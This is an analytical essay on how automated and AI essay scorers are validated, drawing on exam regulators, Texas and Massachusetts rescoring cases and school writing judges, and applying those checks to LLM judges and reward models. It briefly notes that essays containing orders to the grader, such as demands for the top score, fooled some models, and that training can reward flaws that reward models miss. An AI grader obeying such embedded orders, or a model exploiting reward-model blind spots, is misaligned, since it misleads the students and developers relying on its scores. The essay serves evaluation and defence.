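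Other authorities also keep people involved. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, does not allow AI to be the only way of deciding a student's mark (*Principles of AI use in marking*). New Hampshire normally has people grade 15% to 25% of its essays, and in 2024 it temporarily went back to human grading for all of them (Gibson, 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*).

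### Extra evidence for language models

A conventional scorer learns to predict human ratings, so evidence that the ratings are valid also supports its scores. A language model that grades from a rubric alone doesn't learn from those ratings, so its scores need more evidence of their own. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS, 2024) recommends that developers record why they chose the model and which instructions they tried, and have experts compare its explanations with the rubric. It also recommends testing answers that contain orders to the grader, such as a demand for the highest score. Such orders worked on some of the models the researchers tried.

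Developers also need to check that the model gives the same answer the same score each time. GPT-4's scores varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, whereas a fine-tuned Llama model's did not. A company can also withdraw the version that a programme has validated. Casabianca and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed set of answers in every scoring period. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the grader.

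They then compared GPT-4, which had no graded examples, with e-rater on three tests. These are the QWKs with human ratings:

| Test | GPT-4 | E-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core (for future teachers) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 reaches 0.70 only on the GRE, so approval for one test is weak evidence about another. The result also depends on the sample. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings of the TOEFL essays, but 0.79 with the second rater's scores on the smaller set of TOEFL essays that had two human ratings. The two human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.70 with each other, so a programme that looked only at that set might have concluded that GPT-4 was better than a human rater. Small samples can mislead in the same way with newer models.

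### What the Texas rescoring figures can't show

Texas schools can ask the state to have people regrade a student's answers. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. Computers had first graded 58% of those answers, and people 42%.

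It is tempting to conclude that the computers made more mistakes. But that depends on how many of the contested answers the computers had graded in the first place, and the report doesn't give that figure. Treating each request as one score, the possibilities include these:

| Share of contested answers first graded by computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
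| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row uses the computer's share of all reading answers in 2024. If the computer had scored a similar share of the contested answers in 2026, human scores were nearly twice as likely to rise as computer scores.

Even with the right share, these percentages wouldn't be error rates, because districts chose which scores to contest and presumably chose ones that looked too low. Some of those scores came from an unusually strict reading, so a second reading would tend to be higher whether a person or the machine did the first. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores in Dallas went up, compared with a fifth statewide in 2026. Dallas may have been better at choosing which scores to contest. People also grade the answers that are hardest for the machine to score,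 so comparing the two is unfair to the people.

The small number of changed scores is weak evidence that the machine grades well. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed for less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers, but nobody had contested most of the rest. The random tenth that people grade every year is much better evidence. In 2024, the machine's score for each part of an essay exactly matched the human score 49% to 61% of the time, on scales with five or seven possible scores.

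A separate review in 2026 gave extra credit to about 27,200 students for very short typed answers. The automated scorer had graded none of those answers, so the review has no bearing on it (The Gilmer Mirror, *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, 2026).

### A teacher finds an error in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025. The state's education department confirmed that a technical fault had led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The article also says the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

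A teacher in Lowell noticed that three students' scores didn't match their essays. One essay had scored 0 out of 7, but a district official who reread it gave it a 6. The district reported the problem while schools could still challenge preliminary results, and the contractor rescored the affected essays.

People also score 10% of the state's essays as a check. If the 1,400 faulty scores were spread evenly, about 140 of those essays would have had a human score for comparison, yet the department learned of the problem from a school. Averages are a poor way to find such a fault, because even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points. A programme needs an alert for each very large disagreement between human and machine scores, and someone to investigate it.

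### AI judges in school writing assessments

In No More Marking's assessments, judges repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of children's writing, so its AI judges are more like reward models than essay scorers are. Language models now make 90% of the comparisons and people make 10%, enough for people to see every piece twice. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the organisation's education director and chief executive, review the first year. They report that on creative writing, two people agree about 85% of the time and the AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time.

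This evidence comes from the organisation that sells the service. The figures are far above the 54% average for LLM judges on WritingPreferenceBench, but schoolchildren's writing probably varies much more in quality, which makes pairs easier to judge.

Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that the AI judges' scores rise with children's age, as expected, and that a child's results correlate across sessions about as well as under human judging. But they warn that an AI could be reliable while measuring only length. Counting words might produce much the same pattern, since older children generally write more.

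After each assessment, Christodoulou reads the essays on which people and the AI disagree most. She finds that most disagreements come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with handwriting. She can't think of a way to fool the AI judges, but that is much weaker evidence than a test with altered essays would be. No More Marking says it has ideas for such a test. Its earlier post, *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, acknowledged a few smaller disagreements in which the AI seemed to be wrong.

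### Taking the checks to reward models

The comparison with human agreement would transfer well to reward models, but a fixed limit such as 0.70 wouldn't, because people agree much more about some kinds of writing than others. If two readers agree on 70% of story pairs, a reward model that agrees with a reader on 68% is doing nearly as well as a person. The same 68% would be poor on factual questions where readers agree 95% of the time.

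Developers should report this for each genre, with an interval. For a measured accuracy of 75%, the 95% intervals are roughly:

| Pairs in the genre | Interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 58–92% |
| 100 | 67–83% |
| 400 | 71–79% |
| 1,600 | 73–77% |

The intervals are wider if many pairs answer the same instruction. A few hundred pairs per genre is a reasonable minimum, and having several people label some of them would show how much the labellers agree.

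The limit on average scores has no direct equivalent for reward models, because only the differences between rewards are meaningful. But a developer can compare how often the reward model and human readers choose the longer answer, or the one with more jargon. That could reveal biases like the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues found, which an accuracy figure alone would not show. Similar comparisons across dialects could reveal losses like the ones Mire and colleagues measured.

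Developers can estimate a reward model's accuracy on an unfamiliar genre by holding out one genre at a time from training, as essay researchers do with ASAP prompts. The final reward model can still train on all the genres.

The number of genres then matters more than the number of pairs. Suppose a reward model's accuracies on eight held-out genres are 58, 61, 64, 66, 70, 71, 74 and 76%. The average is 67.5%, but a 95% prediction interval for a ninth genre runs from about 52% to 83%, even if each figure comes from thousands of pairs. This assumes the ninth genre resembles the others as much as they resemble one another, which may be optimistic.

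Reward model training could also use a system like Texas's, which sends difficult answers to people. If a training run produces 100,000 answers and people can read 1,000 of them, I would want those 1,000 to include answers with unusually high rewards, answers unlike the reward model's training data, and some chosen at random. Disagreement among several reward models is a useful warning, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that they can all make the same mistake. Detectors for known tricks, such as the BABEL detector, miss new ones.

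The randomly chosen answers matter because nobody knows in advance which flaws to flag. A flaw that occurs in one of every 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 1,000. If training rewards the flaw, it will become more common and easier to find. Readers should see answers to different instructions side by side so they notice repeated habits, such as the word "galactic" in stories.

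A developer also needs to repeat the validation during training, for the same reason that Texas refits its models to each year's answers. For example, people could compare 200 pairs of answers from the current language model every 50 steps. A drop in the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 60% would be well outside the margin of error, and the developer should then stop the run or collect new training data. A run of 200 steps would need only 800 pairs. If the reward model also changes during the run, rescoring a fixed set of answers would help separate changes in the grader from changes in the writing.

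### Designing a variance study

The method that Bouwer and colleagues used on Dutch pupils could show how many tasks and judges an evaluation needs. Suppose a developer wants to rank six language models by how well they write. Each model answers five tasks in each of four genres, which gives 120 texts. Five LLM judges score every text twice, for 1,200 scores, and three people score every text once. The developer then splits the variance by model, genre, task and judge, and looks for the main source of inconsistency:

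| What changes the ranking of the models | What to do |
|---|---|
| The genre | Test more genres and report them separately |
| The task within a genre | Use more tasks |
| The judge | Use more judges, and check whether any favours its own company's model |
| Repeating the same judgement | Average several repeats |
| Using people instead of LLM judges | Replace or retrain the judges |

The human scores are essential, because the analysis would otherwise count any preference that all five judges share as quality.

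For a reward model, the design should compare several answers to the same instruction instead of several language models. Training usually rewards an answer for beating other answers to its instruction, so giving all poems higher rewards than all memos does little harm unless the reward model also misranks memos written for the same instruction.

Some existing studies cover part of this design. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured how far judges share their errors, but didn't vary the genre of writing. For tasks, published accuracy figures allow a rough calculation. Across the four judges and six tasks from LongJudgeBench described earlier, about 24% of the variance in accuracy is between judges and 28% is between tasks. The remaining 48% comes from different judges being better at different tasks, and from chance.

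However, GPT-5.2 accounts for nearly all of that last share. Without it, about 90% of the variance is between tasks, and the three remaining judges are almost interchangeable. Four judges are too few for firm conclusions, but a developer would clearly learn less from adding a fourth judge similar to those three than from adding another kind of task.

### Is evaluating AI a form of measurement?

All these proposals treat the evaluation of AI as measurement, in the sense used in psychology and education. On this view, developers should define a quality, show that their scores reflect it, and limit their claims to what the evidence covers. Chehbouni and colleagues made this case for LLM judges in 2025, drawing on measurement theory from the social sciences. Experiments by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) with edited scientific claims show the benefit, since a test of stability alone would have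 passed judges that missed most of the exaggerations. Casabianca and colleagues mention a related proposal to test language models on underlying types of ability instead of specific tasks.

One objection is that nobody has agreed what a reward model should measure. An exam has a rubric, whereas "the answer people prefer" can mean the most accurate, the friendliest or the easiest to read. Educational testing hasn't fully solved this problem either. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, complains that the best-known comparison of essay scorers never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure. But a developer can at least define a good answer for each genre and check whether readers who follow that definition agree with each other.

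Another objection is that the idea of an underlying ability comes from testing people, who tend to do well on one task if they do well on similar ones. Learned graders may not show this pattern. Among the six reward models compared earlier, accuracy on a general benchmark was almost unrelated to accuracy on stories. If that is typical, a single score for "judging ability" would mean very little, and developers should report results for each task separately.

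Exam programmes can do that because they have few tasks. Even so, the Center for Assessment complained in *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* (2019) that "every item is its own research project", which budgets and deadlines don't allow. The 51 writing categories in WritingPreferenceBench would need about 320,000 human-graded answers, at 6,300 per category. Checking a reward model takes less data than refitting it, and 400 pairs per category would come to about 20,000. But a category such as poetry covers far more than one exam question does, and users will ask for writing that fits no category.

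The hardest difference to overcome is that a reward model changes the writing it grades much faster than coaching changes students' writing. Reward models also have no equivalent of the Lowell teacher, who knew the students and could see that a 0 was wrong.

A developer might reasonably skip many of these checks and test the outcome directly, by training a language model with the reward model and having people compare its answers from before and after training. This is probably the most convincing single test, because it includes the effects of training. It still needs enough tasks in each genre and readers with reliable judgement, and it comes too late to prevent a wasted training run.
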